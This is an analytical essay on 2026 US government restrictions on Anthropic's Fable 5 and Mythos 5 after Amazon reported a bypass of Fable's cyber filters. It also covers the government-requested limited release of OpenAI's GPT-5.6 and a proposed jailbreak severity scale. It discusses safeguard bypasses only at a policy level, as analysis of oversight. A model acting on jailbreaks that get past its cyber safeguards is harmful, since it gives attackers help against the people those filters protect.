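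Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also read the report and argued that Fable had apparently behaved as intended for defensive work. More than 100 security executives and experts urged the administration to ease the restrictions, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *White House Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models Escalate Fight*.

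Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little risk. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because Amazon's researchers may not have pushed the technique as far as an attacker would, and a method that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic had called the underlying abilities too dangerous for general release, and Fable's safety depended on the filters. When Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, reported that the filters had failed, officials could reasonably conclude that they could not yet rule out something worse than the outputs in the report.

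That doubt would justify a provisional limit for as long as it took to try the technique on harder targets, but not an open-ended order with no stated conditions for lifting it.

The measure was also a poor fit for the problem Amazon had reported. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Mythos 5 had no cyber filters to bypass, so the report gave no reason to take it away from vetted defenders. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send every security-related request to Fable's fallback model until the filter was fixed, which would have let users such as translators and accountants keep using Fable.

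### What rests on unnamed sources

The letters, Anthropic's posts and Sacks's statement are on the record, but most of what the public knows about the days before the order does not come from on-the-record sources.

Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. But Nolan notes that a source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials may already have been looking for a reason to act. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

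The two sides also describe the final hours differently. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning that the government considered Fable a threat to national security. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Both accounts of the timing could be true if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of long talks.

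Some reports suggest a different motive. One person told Albergotti (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026) that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. But according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable launched.

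If the concern was who had access to Mythos, the order makes more sense. A ban on foreigners addresses foreign access directly, and that concern would also explain why Mythos came back first, and only to American organisations. But officials might have restored Mythos first because checking a short list of users was quicker than testing a filter. The sequence of events doesn't settle which concern was decisive, and a new filter on Fable would have done nothing about foreign access to Mythos.

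### What Anthropic did to end the controls

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. The company says the filter stops it in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Techopedia reports that the US testing centre, then still called CAISI, verified the 99% figure. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order.

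The figure covers a single technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable would withstand a different one. Anthropic also didn't report the number of attempts, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on how often the technique still works.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't estimate how many more. In an invented example, an increase from 4% of sessions interrupted to 5% would affect another 10,000 sessions in every million. Without an estimate, nobody outside the company can tell whether closing one apparently minor gap justified the disruption to honest users.

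Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to in his letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company would:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- inform the government of any malicious activity

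The second condition goes well beyond the finding. The order concerned two existing models, but Anthropic agreed to work with officials on the release of later ones, and the wording that Reuters quoted sets no end date. The commitment to "work diligently" is also hard to check, so officials could tell a developer that it had not done enough even after months of cooperation. A developer that wants its main product back has little leverage to ask for clearer terms.

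Anthropic made more specific promises. When a model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help them. It will also share new safeguards for independent testing and contribute computing power to government research. These measures could have prevented some of the confusion in June, because officials who had already tested the filter would have had their own evidence to compare with Amazon's report.

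### A scale for safeguard failures

Officials and Anthropic had no common measure of how bad a bypass was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

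Assessors score a bypass on four questions:

| Question | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other public models or tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts' work |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
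| How easily can attackers obtain it? | A trusted researcher has kept it confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if the bypass has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the score on the first question is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

In June, that rule would have made the bypass a CJS-0 if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything Fable did in Amazon's report. The bypass would have scored zero on the first question, so its ease of use wouldn't have affected the rating. An official who suspected that it could do more would have had to show this by trying it on harder flaws. Both sides would have had a specific test to run, though they might still have disagreed.

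Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but it means each capable model a rival releases can lower the score of the next bypass, which is the ratchet critics see in competition clauses.

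The scale triggers a restriction only if someone has tied one to a level, such as a suspension at CJS-3. CAISI or another outside body should then repeat the developer's scoring.

### The request about GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners, roughly 20 customers at first. OpenAI did not name the customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days earlier.

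OpenAI's usual rules did not require a closed launch, given the company's own evidence. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest of the three models, found flaws and some building blocks of attacks but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It still favoured a phased release, because tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

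OpenAI objected to how the government was involved. It argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider release "in the coming weeks". According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

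OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards got in the way of honest work, but twenty customers are a small sample. A problem that affects 5% of customers has a 36% chance of affecting none of the first 20. OpenAI would learn even less about attackers from the preview, because it had chosen partners it trusted. It had better evidence about attackers from automated attacks on its own safeguards, for which it had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

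The limit also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, so the benefit of holding Terra back is unclear. The best justification is that all three models improved markedly at hacking tasks when given more time to reason. A separate finding for each model would have shown whether that improvement was enough to justify restricting it.

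OpenAI announced on 7 July that the models would go on general sale on 9 July. By 8 July it was already widening the preview worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. A single unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had approved the release after CAISI tested the models, and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington during the tests to answer questions. Other outlets repeated the story but credited Axios, so they don't independently confirm it.

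A White House official, also unnamed, denied it in a statement to Axios: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. A week earlier, Lutnick had written publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but Fable was under a licence requirement. GPT-5.6 was not, so the official was right about OpenAI's legal position. However, Techopedia relays a report that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. If he did, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

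### The two cases part by part

| Part | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None published; officials acted on a report of a bypass | None published; the model was below OpenAI's own Critical threshold |
| Finding | Amazon's report, which Anthropic and many outside experts considered minor | OpenAI's tests, which produced parts of an attack but no complete one |
| Measure | Licence for all foreign users, which led to a worldwide shutdown | Access for about 20 customers at first |
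| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI formally; how much the government decided is disputed |
| Term | "Until further notice"; it lasted 18 days | "The coming weeks"; it lasted 13 days |
| Exit condition | None in the order; it ended after a new filter and three undertakings | None published; it ended after government tests, according to one unnamed source |

The GPT-5.6 preview was the milder restriction because nobody lost a tool they were already using, and some defenders had access throughout. By contrast, a British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable before it became unavailable.

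But the order against Anthropic was easier to challenge. It had a signature, a legal basis and a recipient, so lawyers could criticise it and a customer could take it to court. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 had no comparable decision to contest, because OpenAI could cite the government's request and the government could say the choice was OpenAI's.

Unnamed officials did describe something like a trigger. According to Nolan, one told Axios in June that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI considered Sol competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier version, on one test of hacking ability, which may explain why officials took an interest in it. But the official who spoke to Axios named no test or score, and the remark conflicts with the June executive order, which rules out mandatory preclearance.

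### What published rules would have changed

Suppose the Commerce Department had published this rule before Fable's launch:

If someone reports a way past a model's cyber safeguards, CAISI will test the technique on 20 software flaws that no public model has been able to exploit. The test may take up to five days. Until it ends, the developer must send all security-related requests to an older model. If the technique produces a working attack on any of the flaws, the developer must suspend the model for up to 14 days. The suspension ends sooner if a new filter blocks 300 attempts in a row that use the technique. The department must publish its reasons if it renews the suspension.

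If the bypass was minor, as Anthropic said, the rule would have kept Fable on sale for everything except security work and restored full service by 17 June. If it was serious, the rule would have made little difference. Unless the department renewed the suspension, it would have ended by 1 July, the day Fable actually came back.

The test could miss something, because twenty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and a skilled attacker might get more out of the technique than CAISI's staff could in five days. A department that feared this could test with more flaws or for longer, but that would place a greater burden on honest users.

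Anthropic could also have prepared for such a rule by testing its filters against the same kind of flaw before launch and starting the 300 attempts as soon as it had a new filter. In June, however, officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Writing an exit condition in advance would have exposed that problem in time to correct it.

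For GPT-5.6, the most useful rule would have been a published threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control based on the technical features that worry it, so that every developer knows when the government is likely to be concerned. OpenAI could then have asked for the tests earlier and perhaps launched on time. A fixed term would have mattered less. The restriction lasted 13 days, so a 30-day limit would not have brought the release forward, but it would have given customers a date to plan around.

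A rule of this kind would not have stopped Amazon's researchers from finding the bypass after the launch, or enabled Anthropic to identify which of its users were foreigners. Any immediate ban based on nationality would have led to the same shutdown, so the department would also have needed to choose a different measure.

A published trigger about safeguards would not have covered a suspicion that a China-linked group already had access to Mythos. Officials may have secret evidence for such a suspicion. They would need a separate emergency power to act on it, with a deadline for showing the evidence to a judge or an expert with security clearance.

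The rule would also have worked only if officials were willing to follow it. Ten days after the executive order set up a voluntary review, Lutnick used a different law against Anthropic. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued. A published rule would have made a departure from normal practice easier to see, but only a law limiting the department's other powers could have prevented one.
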